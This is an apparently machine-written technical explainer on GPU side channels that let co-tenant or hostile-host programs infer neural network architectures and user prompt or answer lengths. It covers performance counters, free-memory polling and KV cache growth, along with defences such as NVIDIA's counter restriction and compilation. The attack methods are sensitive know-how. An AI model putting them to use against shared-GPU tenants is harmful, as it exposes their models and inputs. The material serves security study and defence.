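# GPU side channels visible to software: what they reveal about neural networks and their inputs

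## What is a GPU side channel, and who can use one?

A side channel is an unintended signal, such as the time a job takes or the power a chip draws, from which an observer can infer data they cannot read. A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor built to do many simple calculations at once, and most large neural networks run on one or more of them. Different people's programs often share a GPU or run on neighbouring GPUs in one server. Each program normally has its own GPU address space, which keeps the others from reading its data. But the programs still compete for caches, memory and time, so one program's work changes how fast another runs, and the second program can detect this by timing itself.

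*Side Channel Attacks on GPUs* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2019) described three sources of leakage that a spy program with ordinary user rights could reach at the time: the amount of free memory on the GPU, the GPU's performance counters, and how long the spy's own operations took. Performance counters are hardware registers that count events such as memory reads, and they are meant for tuning software. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) also lists power consumption, which software can sometimes read from built-in sensors, and electromagnetic emissions, which require a probe near the chip.

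### From a request to a stream of kernels

Software for a GPU starts on the CPU. NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, a guide to its CUDA platform for general computing on GPUs, calls the CPU and its memory the host, and the GPU and its memory the device. These are the usual terms because most published attacks target NVIDIA hardware.

Suppose a user sends a question to a chatbot. The serving program on the CPU has already allocated device memory and copied the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) into it. The program turns the question into tokens, the numbered word fragments that a language model works with, and copies them to the GPU over a link that is usually PCIe or NVIDIA's NVLink. It then starts launching kernels, which are functions that run on the GPU. One kernel might multiply two matrices and the next normalise the result. Every launch goes through the driver, the system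 software that sets up the work on the GPU. At the end, the program copies the result back to host memory.

In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues counted about 19,000 kernel launches in a single inference run of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model with 1.3 billion weights. The same run made 905 memory copies and freed memory once. An observer who can detect launches therefore gets thousands of data points from one request.

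Each launch starts many threads, grouped into blocks, and each block runs on one of the GPU's compute units, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors (SMs). The H100, the data-centre GPU that Gu and colleagues used, has 132 SMs. Each has a small, fast L1 cache. All SMs share a larger L2 cache, which holds 50 MB on this H100, and the device memory behind it, which holds 80 GB. GPT-Neo's weights, at two bytes each, fill about 2.6 GB, some fifty times the size of the L2 cache, so every pass through the model pushes much of the other data out of that cache. Another program that had data there will then read it more slowly.

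The stream of kernels depends on the network because each layer usually becomes one or more kernels, and the layer's dimensions determine how much work they do. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes about 2mkn arithmetic operations. Doubling the widths of two consecutive layers therefore quadruples the arithmetic in the second, and its kernel runs longer and moves more data. In *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) observed such differences from outside while image-recognition networks trained on a shared GPU. VGG-13 has two more layers than VGG-11, and its repeating pattern was longer. Adding batch normalisation, an extra operation after each layer, lengthened the pattern again. Four versions of another network, ShuffleNet V2, have the same number of layers but different numbers of filters per layer. Their patterns were about equally long but differed in the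 measured times.

A recorded trace depends on the network and on the software and GPU that ran it. For example, a software library may merge several operations into one kernel, so the same network produces fewer and longer launches.

### Why the text affects the running time

A language model first processes the whole prompt in parallel (prefill), then produces the answer one token at a time, running the full model for each token (decode). To avoid recomputing earlier tokens, the model stores a key vector and a value vector for each of them in every attention layer. This store, called the KV cache, grows by one entry per token, and the model rereads all of it at every decode step (*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, 2026).

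Prefill and decode are limited by different parts of the GPU. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) applies a standard bound to both phases, in which the achievable speed is at most min(P, B × I), where P is the peak arithmetic rate, B is the memory bandwidth, and I is the number of operations the software performs per byte it fetches. Prefill uses each fetched weight for many tokens at once, so I is high and the arithmetic rate limits speed. Decode for a single user uses each weight once per step, so I is low and memory bandwidth limits speed.

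This gives a rough formula for how long an answer takes. Let W be the size of the weights, k the size of the KV cache per token, n the number of prompt tokens and T the number of answer tokens. With one user and memory as the bottleneck, decode takes about

(T × W + k × (n × T + T²/2)) / B.

*From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of KV cache management, gives k as roughly 320 KiB for a typical model with 70 billion weights. Those weights fill 140 GB at two bytes each. After a 1,000-token prompt, the cache adds about 0.2% to the data the GPU must fetch per step, so the decode time is nearly proportional to the length of the answer. After a 128K-token prompt, the cache occupies 40 GiB and adds about 30%, so the speed of each step also depends noticeably on the prompt's length.

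Prefill time also grows with the prompt's length, but is sometimes too short to measure. Gu and colleagues found that the prefill of Llama-3.2 1B was so short that the prompt's length was very difficult to infer. They could tell the phases apart in GPT-Neo because prefill kernels run longer, so launches come less often than in decode. All of this assumes the GPU handles one request at a time. Busy servers decode many users' requests together as a batch, so a trace mixes them.

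### Ways of sharing a GPU

By default, programs on an NVIDIA GPU take turns. Each program runs in a context, the GPU's counterpart of a process, with its own address space. A hardware scheduler gives one context the GPU for a time slice and then switches to the next. Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets kernels from several processes run at the same time. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides one GPU into instances with their own hardware. Tenants can also each have their own GPU and share only the server.

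| Arrangement | Do programs run at the same moment? | What each has to itself | What they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time slices | No | Address space; the compute units during its slice | Caches, memory bandwidth, compute units in turn |
| MPS | Yes | Address space, on GPUs since the Volta generation | Caches, memory bandwidth and capacity, scheduling hardware |
| MIG | Yes | SMs, L2 cache slices, memory controllers, memory | The link to the CPU |
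| Separate GPUs | Yes | A whole GPU and its memory | The server and its links |

The way a GPU is shared determines which signals exist. Jin, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, point out that a spy cannot watch for collisions on a bus under time slicing, because the spy and the victim never run at the same time. The spy can still use components that keep their contents when the GPU switches between programs, such as caches, and the length of its wait between turns.

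The operator decides how often strangers share a GPU. Many operators use Kubernetes, software that distributes work across servers. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* says that a request there typically gets exclusive access to a GPU, and that an administrator has to configure time-sliced sharing. It also warns that tenants who share a GPU this way have no memory or fault isolation from each other. Since each context still has its own address space, this probably means that one tenant can use up the memory another needs, not that it can read the other's data.

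Some public clouds rent out shared GPUs. Jin and colleagues name offerings from Microsoft Azure, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and Vultr. These rely on NVIDIA's vGPU technology, in which each customer's virtual machine (VM) appears to have its own GPU. A manager program in the hypervisor, the software that runs the VMs, divides the GPU memory between them, and a scheduler allocates time slices.

Unrelated users are less likely to share a GPU through MPS. NVIDIA's *Multi-Process Service* (2025) recommends it only for cooperating processes that in effect form a single application, and by default an MPS server accepts only processes that run under its own user account. An administrator can lift that restriction, but doing so reduces isolation between users.

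NVIDIA markets MIG for customers who do not trust each other. NVIDIA says each instance has separate paths through the entire memory system, so one customer's load should not affect another's speed. On the A100, the first GPU with MIG, the smallest instance has about a seventh of the SMs and an eighth of the memory. NVIDIA now offers MIG on Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, with up to seven instances per GPU.

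### Two observers

The weaker observer is an unprivileged co-tenant, whose program or rented VM runs on the victim's GPU or in the same server, and who has no rights over the victim or the machine. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the attacker runs ordinary user-level code without access to the driver's internals. Jin and colleagues consider an attacker who controls only its own VM. A co-tenant also has to share a GPU or server with the intended victim. Jin and colleagues assume this in their threat model, but it may be the hardest step in a large cloud.

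The stronger observer is a hostile host, meaning a dishonest operator or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor. On an ordinary server, this observer doesn't need side channels because it can read a tenant's memory directly. It needs them only if the tenant works inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware-isolated computation that the machine's operator is not supposed to read or alter. A confidential VM provides this on the CPU, and the CC mode of recent NVIDIA GPUs extends it to the GPU. The host then no longer sees the data, but it still controls everything outside the TEE, including when the VM runs and the transfer of encrypted traffic between CPU and GPU.

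A defence against co-tenants can be useless against the host's operator. If the driver reserves performance counters for administrators, ordinary co-tenants can't read them, but the operator, who is an administrator, still can. Renting a whole GPU removes the other tenants from it but leaves the customer just as exposed to the host.

### Four secrets

Mohammadi and colleagues divide an attacker's possible targets into a network's architecture, its parameters and its inputs. The architecture category is worth splitting further, because recognising a published model is far easier than working out the architecture of a private one.

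An observer needs only about 4.3 bits of information (log₂ 20) to recognise which of 20 known models is running, but even that can be useful. Gu and colleagues note that knowing which model is running gives an attacker a clue to the purpose of the work and lets them prepare inputs that exploit the model's known weaknesses. Some services also choose a model according to what the user asked, so identifying the model reveals something about the prompt.

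Reconstructing the structure of an unknown network means finding the number, kinds and sizes of its layers without a list of candidates to choose from. A competitor might want this because designing a network takes expert work. Making a working copy of the model would also require its weights.

Weights are a much larger secret, about 21 billion bits for GPT-Neo 1.3B at 16 bits per weight. Gu and colleagues also built a covert channel, in which two cooperating programs deliberately use a leak to pass messages. It carried at most 1.57 kilobits per second, and sending the weights at that rate would take about five months. A victim program does not cooperate, and an ordinary matrix multiplication performs the same operations whatever numbers the matrix holds, so an attacker can learn almost nothing about them from its duration. However, some software skips multiplications by zero, and Mohammadi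 and colleagues cite a timing attack on networks run this way that predicted the class the network assigned to an input.

Users' inputs are the fourth secret. Running time reveals more about a text's length than its content, because it depends directly on the number of tokens, while the choice of words affects it mostly by changing the length of the answer. Lengths can still narrow down the task. For example, a long prompt with a short answer suggests summarisation.

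### How researchers turn traces into scores

Most attacks use a classifier, a small neural network, to decode a trace. To train it, the attacker runs every candidate model on a machine similar to the victim's, records what the spy program measures, and labels each recording with the model's name. The attacker then records a trace from the real victim and feeds it to the classifier, which predicts the name of the victim's model.

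Gu and colleagues did this for 20 language models. They recorded 300 traces per model with varying prompts. Each trace lasted three seconds, with a measurement every 0.2 milliseconds, and they thinned its 15,000 points to 3,000. They scored the classifier by five-fold cross-validation, training it on four fifths of the traces and testing it on the remaining fifth, and repeating this until every fifth had been tested. The average F1 score was 94.28%, compared with about 5% for random guessing. Training and test traces came from the same H100 system, so the score does not show how well the classifier would do on another machine.

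Kim and colleagues tested whether their classifier's accuracy depended on the pictures the victim trained on. The classifier had learned from 20 image networks as they trained on one set of pictures. Its average F1 score was 94.80% when the victim trained on the same pictures and 94.00% when the victim trained on entirely different ones, so it had evidently learned to recognize the networks rather than the data.

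The F1 score combines precision and recall. Suppose a classifier is tested on 100 traces from each of 20 models and labels 110 traces "model A", of which 90 really are from model A. Precision is the share of those labels that are correct, 90/110 or 0.82. Recall is the share of model A's traces that the classifier found, 90/100 or 0.90. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.86. Researchers usually compute it for each model and report the average.

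Both experiments are closed-world tests, in which the victim's model is known to be on the list. A classifier of this type always returns a name from its list, even when the victim runs something else. Its precision and F1 score also depend on how common each model is. In the example, the classifier mislabeled 20 of the 1,900 traces from other models as "model A", a false-alarm rate of about 1%. If the attacker watched 100,000 workloads of which only 100 were model A, and the error rates stayed the same, the classifier would find 90 of the 100 and raise about 1,050 false alarms. Precision would fall to 8%, and the F1 score for model A would drop from 0.86 to about 0.14.

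## How do performance counters reveal a network's layers?

A GPU's performance counters record events such as cache hits, cache misses and cycles in which threads wait for data. Programs can read them through CUPTI, NVIDIA's profiling interface. *Rendered Insecure* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2018) found that a program on an NVIDIA GPU could read only the counts for its own kernels. Those counts are still useful to a spy because other programs affect them. If the victim's data evicts the spy's data from the cache, the spy's next kernel has cache misses that it would not have had on an idle GPU.

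The spy therefore runs the same short kernel repeatedly and reads its own counters after each run. Suppose the kernel rereads 1,000 blocks of data that fit in the cache. On an idle GPU, nearly all the reads are hits. If 600 miss, the victim has displaced roughly 600 blocks since the last run. A series of these readings shows how heavily the victim used the cache over time, and other counters similarly track memory traffic and use of the arithmetic units.

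### Why different layers disturb the counters differently

A convolution layer slides small filters across an image, so it uses each weight at thousands of positions. A fully connected layer multiplies its input by one large matrix and, for a single input, uses each weight only once. A pooling layer shrinks the image, for example by keeping the largest value in each 2 × 2 square, and has no weights. The table shows the load for one layer of each type, assuming four-byte numbers, a single input, and a GPU that moves every value once.

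| Layer | Arithmetic operations | Data read | Data written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, 3 × 3 filters, 64 channels in and out, 56 × 56 image | 231 million | 0.95 MB | 0.80 MB |
| Fully connected, 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs | 34 million | 67 MB | 0.02 MB |
| Pooling, 2 × 2, on the convolution's output | 0.15 million | 0.80 MB | 0.20 MB |

The convolution does about 130 operations per byte and competes with a spy mainly for the arithmetic units. The fully connected layer does half an operation per byte, reads a lot and writes almost nothing. Pooling finishes quickly and reads four times as much as it writes. These differences shrink when a batch of many inputs lets the fully connected layer reuse its weights, which makes it look more like the convolution, or when a large L2 cache absorbs much of the traffic between small layers.

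### The first attack recovered one number

Naghibijouybari and colleagues believed they had built the first general side-channel attacks between programs on a GPU. On a CPU, a spy program can often work out which part of a cache the victim used, and from that infer which data or code the victim accessed. They judged this virtually impossible on a GPU, where thousands of threads share small caches and a spy can't tell which thread caused a miss. They used totals from the performance counters instead.

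The spy program had ordinary user rights and used MPS to run at the same time as the victim. It placed at least one block of threads on every SM, so that it shared an SM with the victim's threads wherever they ran. Some groups of its threads read from the caches, and others occupied the arithmetic units. The spy launched several hundred kernels in a row during a single victim kernel and saved a set of counter values from each of its own.

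The victim was a small program from Rodinia, a collection of GPU benchmarks, that trains a network by back-propagation, the standard training algorithm. The researchers varied the number of neurons in the network's input layer from 64 to 65,536 and recorded ten traces for each size. They then trained classifiers to identify the size from statistics of each counter's readings, such as the mean, slope and skew. The most informative counters included writes to device memory and misses in the L2 cache. The best classifier, which compares a trace with the three most similar stored traces, had a precision of 88.6% and an F1 score of 86.6%.

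This was a modest result by later standards. The attack recovered a single number, from a list of sizes that the researchers had already recorded, and that number changed the width of the input layer by a factor of about a thousand. It did not recover how many layers the network had, or of what type. All the reported results come from one desktop card, the GeForce GTX 745, although Naghibijouybari and colleagues confirmed that the leak existed on two other generations of NVIDIA GPU. The counters could carry more than this experiment took from them, however. In the same paper, a spy used them to tell apart the front pages of 200 websites as a browser drew them, with 93% precision. (Another of the paper's attacks queried free memory instead.)

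### Leaky DNN: from one number to a sequence of layers

Two years later, Wei, Zhang and colleagues tried to recover a whole architecture with an attack called *Leaky DNN* (2020). As Mohammadi and colleagues describe it, the victim trains a network on a shared GPU, where the attacker can run its own CUDA kernels but cannot access the victim's model or code. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) adds that the two programs belong to different VMs and take turns on the GPU in time slices.

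The spy and the victim never run at the same moment, so the spy measures the effect of switching between them. When the spy's next turn comes, the caches hold data the victim left there, so the spy has to fetch its own data from memory again. The spy's counters record this extra work, and the amount depends on what the victim was doing during its slice.

A short layer might end before the spy has taken more than one or two readings. To get more, the attacker runs several lightweight spy kernels at once, which take GPU time away from the victim and make each of its layers last longer. If a layer takes 2 ms and the spy gets a reading every 2 ms, a tenfold slowdown turns one reading into ten. The victim's training also takes longer, which an attentive customer could notice.

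The attacker then has to decide which layer each reading in a long series belongs to. *Leaky DNN* uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes a series in order and carries information forward, so its label for a reading can depend on the readings before it. The problem resembles speech recognition, where a program turns a continuous signal into a sequence of words, and *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019) had already borrowed methods from that field. That attack took its signal from the memory bus and the PCIe link, which an ordinary co-tenant can't monitor.

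After the first LSTM labels the layers as convolution, pooling or fully connected, separate LSTMs estimate the hyperparameters, the settings that fix each layer's dimensions. These settings include the number of neurons, the number and size of the filters, and the stride (how far a filter moves at each step). Finally, the attacker corrects the sequence of layers using common design rules, such as that convolution usually comes before pooling.

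The correction matters because errors accumulate across layers. VGG16, one of the networks in the test, has 16 layers with weights. An attack that labelled each of them correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 right in only 44% of attempts.

Mohammadi and colleagues report that *Leaky DNN* reconstructed VGG16 and another image network, ZFNet, "with high precision", but give no percentage for the layers or the hyperparameters. Both networks are well-known published designs in which each layer feeds the next, the kind of network where design rules help most. A company's private network is worth stealing partly because it departs from the usual designs, so the same rules could replace a correct label with a wrong one.

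### EZClone: totals instead of a time series

*EZClone* (O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu, 2023) used only totals and averages for each kernel instead of a time series. These came from a mode of nvprof, an NVIDIA profiling tool, that discards the order in which the kernels ran. The study profiled 36 image networks written in PyTorch, a software framework for neural networks. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, identified every architecture from just three of the values in a profile.

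Anwar, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues (2023) expanded this work in *InferNet*. The current version, from January 2026, covers 90 candidates, including some language models, although 24 of the 90 are TensorFlow versions of other networks in the set. They argue that totals are more robust than a time series because the scheduler can change the order and timing of kernels from run to run, while the totals stay nearly the same. A single profile of each candidate was enough to train most of their classifiers.

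The totals reveal so much because NVIDIA's libraries contain many kernels for the same operation and choose between them according to the layer's type and size. For example, a 3 × 3 convolution can call a different kernel from a 5 × 5 one. GoogLeNet, an image network, spent 32% of its GPU time in one convolution kernel that uses the Winograd method, which reduces the number of multiplications. InceptionV3, a later network from the same family, spent 39% in kernels that compute convolutions by Fourier transform. RoBERTa, a language model, spent 45% in two matrix-multiplication kernels. The three most useful values across the PyTorch networks were the total and average time in one matrix-multiplication kernel and the total time in a kernel that adds up partial results.

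Anwar and colleagues also tested how well their classifiers worked when the victim differed from the training examples. The table gives the share of networks that two of their seven classifiers identified exactly, and the share for which naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, found at least the right family.

| How the victim differs from the training profiles | Random forest, exact | Naive Bayes, exact | Naive Bayes, family |
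|---|---|---|---|
| Same GPU and framework | 100% | 99.7% | Not reported |
| Pruned to 50% of capacity, with a new final layer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The other of two GPU models | 42.5–45.3% | 71.4–74.6% | 96.3–96.7% |
| The other of two frameworks | 41.1–51.6% | 58.2–64.1% | 78.3–80.0% |
| None, after training on both frameworks | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The method is nearly perfect if the attacker can copy the victim's hardware and software, and much weaker otherwise. The paper's summary figure of 75% across GPUs is the best result of any classifier. The random forest, which did best on matching hardware, identified fewer than half the networks on the other GPU. The two GPUs, a Tesla T4 and a Quadro RTX 8000, also belong to the same generation, and a newer one might be harder. The exact percentages deserve some caution because, in one test, a classifier put the right network first in 28.1%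 of cases but among its top five in only 26.8%, which is impossible if both figures describe the same predictions.

The bigger limitation is the access the attack requires. The attacker must have an executable file containing the model, run it, and profile that run. This could happen when a company ships a compiled model to its customers but wants to keep the architecture secret. The profile describes a program that the attacker started, so this is not a case of one tenant spying on another. The spies of 2018 and 2020 had only the disturbances in their own counters to work from, whereas this attacker gets the names of the victim's kernels, which often identify the operation.

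### What compilers do to the mapping

The drop between frameworks occurs because PyTorch and TensorFlow run largely different kernels for the same networks. The mapping from kernels to layers therefore holds only for a particular set of software, and compilers can change it again.

A compiler for neural networks, such as the open-source TVM, rewrites a trained network into faster code. One of its main methods is fusion, which merges several operations into one kernel. Suppose a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, follows the convolution from the first table. If the two run as separate kernels, the convolution writes 0.8 MB to memory, and the ReLU reads it back and writes another 0.8 MB. A fused kernel applies the ReLU before it writes anything, which saves 1.6 MB of traffic and one launch. A spy who counts launches or memory traffic can then no longer see the boundary between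 the two operations. Measuring arithmetic hardly helps the spy detect the ReLU, because its roughly 0.2 million operations are less than a thousandth of the convolution's.

Compilers can also fuse operations from different layers, so the attacker sees one kernel where the network has two layers and has to infer the second from the layers around it.

Mindgard, an AI security company, has proposed compilation as a defence for this reason. It reports that compiling networks with TVM made one type of extraction attack up to about 43% less effective. The networks also ran faster, which makes this defence attractive because most others slow the model down. But an attack trained on uncompiled networks is a weak test of the defence, since an attacker can compile networks and train on those too.

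In *Layer Sequence Extraction of Optimized DNNs Using Side-Channel Information Leaks* (2024), Sun, Jiang and colleagues recorded GPU traces of networks compiled with TVM and recovered their layer sequences in two phases. In the first, a recurrent network (the family that includes LSTMs) learns the typical patterns of fusion within and between layers, and predicts which operations the fused kernels contain. In the second, another model learns how operations and layers follow one another over time, and turns the predicted operations into a sequence of layers. Earlier methods often failed to train properly on such traces, so Sun and colleagues devised a new way of encoding the sequence. They report better results than previous extraction attacks.

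Fusion makes the mapping harder to learn but not random, because the same network compiled in the same way yields the same kernels. Mohammadi and colleagues draw a similar lesson from *DeepCache*, an attack on compiled networks that run on CPUs, where the compiler's optimisations introduced regular patterns. Fusion is probably most useful as a defence when the attacker doesn't know which compiler and settings the victim used.

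### NVIDIA restricts the counters to administrators

Naghibijouybari and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA before publishing them. They suggested that vendors limit how often or how precisely programs can read the counters and similar values, so that developers could keep using them. They tested both limits against the memory-query attack but not against attacks that use the counters. NVIDIA instead restricted who can read the counters.

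According to Naghibijouybari and colleagues' 2019 paper, NVIDIA published a security advisory and applied for an entry in the public register of vulnerabilities. *CVE-2018-6260 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a side channel through the performance counters that may give access to application data. An attacker needs local user access and can't use the flaw over a network. *Nvidia Patches Eight Security Vulnerabilities Across Most Product Lines*, from Tom's Hardware, reported that the flaw did not count as critical for this reason. That is reasonable for a home computer but less reassuring for a shared server, where every tenant who can run code on the GPU is a local user.

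NVIDIA released the fix in February 2019 with driver version 419.17 for Windows and matching Linux drivers. After installing the driver, administrators also had to disable non-administrators' access to the performance counters, according to NVIDIA release notes quoted in a forum post titled *Latest Nvidia Drivers Patch Security Vulnerabilities*. On Windows, the setting is under "Manage GPU Performance Counters" in the NVIDIA Control Panel. Current drivers restrict access by default, and an administrator has to lift the restriction before other users can profile their code.

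Where the restriction is on, an ordinary tenant can still time its own work but can't read the hardware counters, even for its own kernels. The restriction stops the 2018 attack and *Leaky DNN* in their published form, since both depend on counter readings.

How often clouds leave the counters open is much less clear. Anwar and colleagues say that enforcement is uneven, that some deployments let ordinary users profile by default, and that old versions of the profiling tools may still work inside containers, which package a program with the software it needs. However, they don't count the providers. They collected profiles on Google Colaboratory, a public service, so at least one large platform allowed some profiling. But they profiled their own programs, which doesn't establish that one customer could observe another.

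Their point about containers also seems doubtful for the hardware counters, because NVIDIA put the restriction in the driver, and containers on one server all use the host's driver. An old copy of nvprof inside a container should run into the same restriction as a new one. It is more likely that an operator has lifted the restriction so that developers can tune their code, or has started containers with administrator rights. Someone who rents a VM is usually its administrator, so a check inside the VM won't stop them. Protection then depends on whether the hypervisor passes the counters through. NVIDIA's CC mode disables the counters.

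The restriction also applies only to NVIDIA's hardware. In 2019, Naghibijouybari and colleagues found that ordinary programs could read similar counters on the GPUs that Intel and Qualcomm build into their processors. Intel's counters included memory throughput and stall time, both of which another program's work can affect.

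## How much of a network can be read from GPU memory allocation?

GPU programs often need to check how much memory is free before allocating more. CUDA's function for this, cudaMemGetInfo, returns the GPU's free and total memory in bytes. The free figure normally covers the whole GPU, so it falls when any program allocates memory and rises when that program releases it. A spy can follow another program's allocations by calling the function repeatedly and subtracting each reading from the one before. The spy doesn't have to compete with the victim for caches or compute units, and NVIDIA's 2019 restriction, which covers only the performance counters, doesn't prevent the attack.

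Other interfaces give the same information. Graphics programs can use an extension to OpenGL, and Naghibijouybari and colleagues list equivalents for AMD's GPUs. The NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), described in NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide*, reports memory use along with power, temperature and clock speeds, and supplies the figures for the command-line tool nvidia-smi. It can also list the processes on a GPU and the memory each one uses. The classifier in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses nine NVML readings, including memory use, taken once a second to recognise what kind of work a GPU is doing. These readings are available on every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016.

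Whether `cudaMemGetInfo` reflects other processes' memory use depends on the operating system. In *cudaMemGetInfo no longer returns free memory for full system*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, two processes on Linux got the same free-memory figure, which reflected what both had allocated. Users on Windows 10 reported that the function counted only their own process's memory use. A reply said that Windows, not CUDA, manages the memory of most desktop cards and supplies the figure, so its meaning can change when Microsoft changes its software.

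A GPU also allocates memory in fixed steps, which limits how precisely a spy can measure an allocation. Naghibijouybari and colleagues saw steps as small as 128 KB in 2018. On newer cards, one of CUDA's low-level allocation functions has a minimum of 2 MiB, as a user found on an RTX 3090 in *Virtual memory management minimum granularity*. The steps can be much larger. In *About cudaMallocManaged() granularity*, a user with an A100 allocated 16 MiB of unified memory, which the CPU and GPU share, and free memory fell by 128 MiB. NVIDIA doesn't publish the rules for these step sizes. A small request may also fit into a block that the program already holds, in which case the reading doesn't change.

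### The first targets were browsers

*Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016) describes how an attacker can monitor the amount of free GPU memory. A sudden large rise means that a victim has just released a big block, and the attacker can then try to read the data left in it. Two years later, Naghibijouybari and colleagues showed that the sizes and times of allocations are revealing even if the attacker never reads any leftover data.

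The attack targeted the Chrome browser, which displays a web page by uploading images of its parts to GPU memory. The number and sizes of these images depend on the page. A spy program checked the amount of free GPU memory every 60 microseconds while the researchers loaded the front pages of 200 websites ten times each. They reduced each trace to 37 statistics, such as the number of allocations and their average size. A random forest then identified the website from these statistics with 90.4% precision.

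That figure applies to a browser set to draw the pages' shapes on the GPU. With Chrome's default settings at the time, precision fell to 59%. Window size also affected accuracy. A classifier trained on full-screen windows was 82% accurate on one smaller window size and 63% on another.

The same readings revealed when a user typed. Facebook's password box took 1,024 KB of GPU memory, and Chrome redrew it every 600 milliseconds while the cursor blinked. A keystroke made Chrome redraw it at once, so an early allocation meant the user had typed a character. The spy measured the time between keystrokes with a typical error of about 6 milliseconds. Earlier research had shown that these intervals give clues to which characters were typed.

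Naghibijouybari and colleagues then tested two defences on 50 websites. Even a severe limit on how often a program could query free memory left the attack's precision at about 40%. Rounding the reported figure to multiples of 8,192 KB cut precision to about 7%. Combining a query limit with rounding to 4,096 KB cut it to almost 4%, close to the 2% expected from guessing.

Rounding is a much weaker defense for large neural networks. Most of the browser's allocations were only 128 KB, whereas a single weight matrix in a language model can take 32 or 128 MiB. Both sizes are multiples of 8 MiB, so the rounding that defeated the website attack wouldn't change them. However, the paper didn't test what free memory would reveal about a neural network, because its attack on one used performance counters.

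### From memory steps to layers

The first layer of ResNet-50, an image network, outputs 64 channels of 112 × 112 numbers. At four bytes per number, the output takes 64 × 112 × 112 × 4 = 3,211,264 bytes, or about 3.06 MiB. If the program allocates this output separately and the GPU allocates memory in steps of 2 MiB, free memory falls by 4 MiB. Any number of channels from 42 to 83 would cause the same drop. With steps of 128 KiB, only 63, 64 or 65 channels would match the observed drop. Even an exact measurement wouldn't determine the shape, because 256 channels of 56 × 56 numbers take the same number of bytes.

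Weights give a clearer signal in language models because they take up so much memory. A standard transformer layer of width d has four d × d matrices for attention and two d × 4d matrices in its feed-forward part. Together they contain 4d² + 8d² = 12d² weights. At d = 4,096, that is about 201 million weights, or 403 MB at two bytes each, so 32 such layers need about 12.9 GB.

But a network with 48 layers of width 3,344 needs almost the same amount:

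| | 32 layers, width 4,096 | 48 layers, width 3,344 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for all layers | 12.885 GB | 12.882 GB |
| One attention matrix, in steps of 2 MiB | 32 MiB | 22 MiB |
| One feed-forward matrix, in steps of 2 MiB | 128 MiB | 86 MiB |
| Number of matrices | 192 | 288 |

The totals differ by about 3 MB, which other parts of the network can easily hide. For example, the table that converts tokens into vectors takes 262 MB for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens at width 4,096. Widths are usually multiples of 64 or 128, so a designer would probably avoid 3,344 but could choose 3,328. The 48 layers would then take 126 MB less than the 32 wider ones, but a larger vocabulary could make up the difference, so the total would still be ambiguous.

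The number format adds another unknown. Weights commonly take two bytes, one byte or half a byte each, so if a spy sees 16 GB of weights, the network could have 8 billion, 16 billion or 32 billion of them.

A series of readings can distinguish the two networks in the table if the program allocates each matrix just before copying it to the GPU. The spy would then see a pattern of four smaller steps and two larger ones, repeated 32 times for one network and 48 times for the other. The queries would be fast enough, because copying 32 MiB at 25 GB/s, a realistic rate for a PCIe link, takes 1.3 milliseconds, and the 2018 spy could take about 20 readings in that time.

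### What a growing KV cache would reveal

Weights stay the same size while a language model runs, but its KV cache grows with the text. Each token's entry has one key and one value per key-value head in every layer (a head is one of the parallel parts of an attention layer), so its size in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number.

For a model with 36 layers, eight key-value heads, a head size of 128 and two-byte numbers, the formula gives 147,456 bytes (144 KiB) per token. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) checked the formula against such a model on vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. vLLM had 25.58 GiB for the cache and reported room for 186,288 tokens, or 143.98 KiB per token.

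If a server allocated this cache only as needed, a 1,000-token prompt would reduce free memory by about 141 MiB during prefill. If the model then produced 50 tokens a second, free memory would keep falling by about 7 MiB a second until the answer ended. If memory were allocated in steps of 2 MiB, a spy could measure the length of both the prompt and the answer to within about 14 tokens.

The spy has to know the model to convert bytes into tokens. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives 327,680 bytes per token for Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) lists the same memory per layer for Qwen-2.5-72B, which also has 80 layers, so the two caches grow at the same rate. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its keys and values and needs only 1,152 bytes per token in each layer, or about 70,000 across its 61 layers.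 A growth of 100 MB could therefore mean 305 tokens of Llama-3-70B or about 1,400 tokens of DeepSeek-V3. Slow growth doesn't indicate a small model either, since DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights.

Busy servers make the conversion even harder. *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) explains that every active request has its own cache, so total memory use depends on both the number of running requests and their lengths. Memory use grows by the same amount whether two requests each gain one token or one request gains two. When a request finished, the server would release its whole cache at once, and the size of that release would give the combined length of the prompt and answer. But a server that runs out of memory may also discard an unfinished request's cache and recompute it later, and a spy could mistake that release for the end of an answer.

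### Most current software hides these changes

This assumes that each change in a program's memory use also changes the GPU's free memory. In much of today's software it doesn't, because requesting memory from the driver is slow and the software avoids doing it every time.

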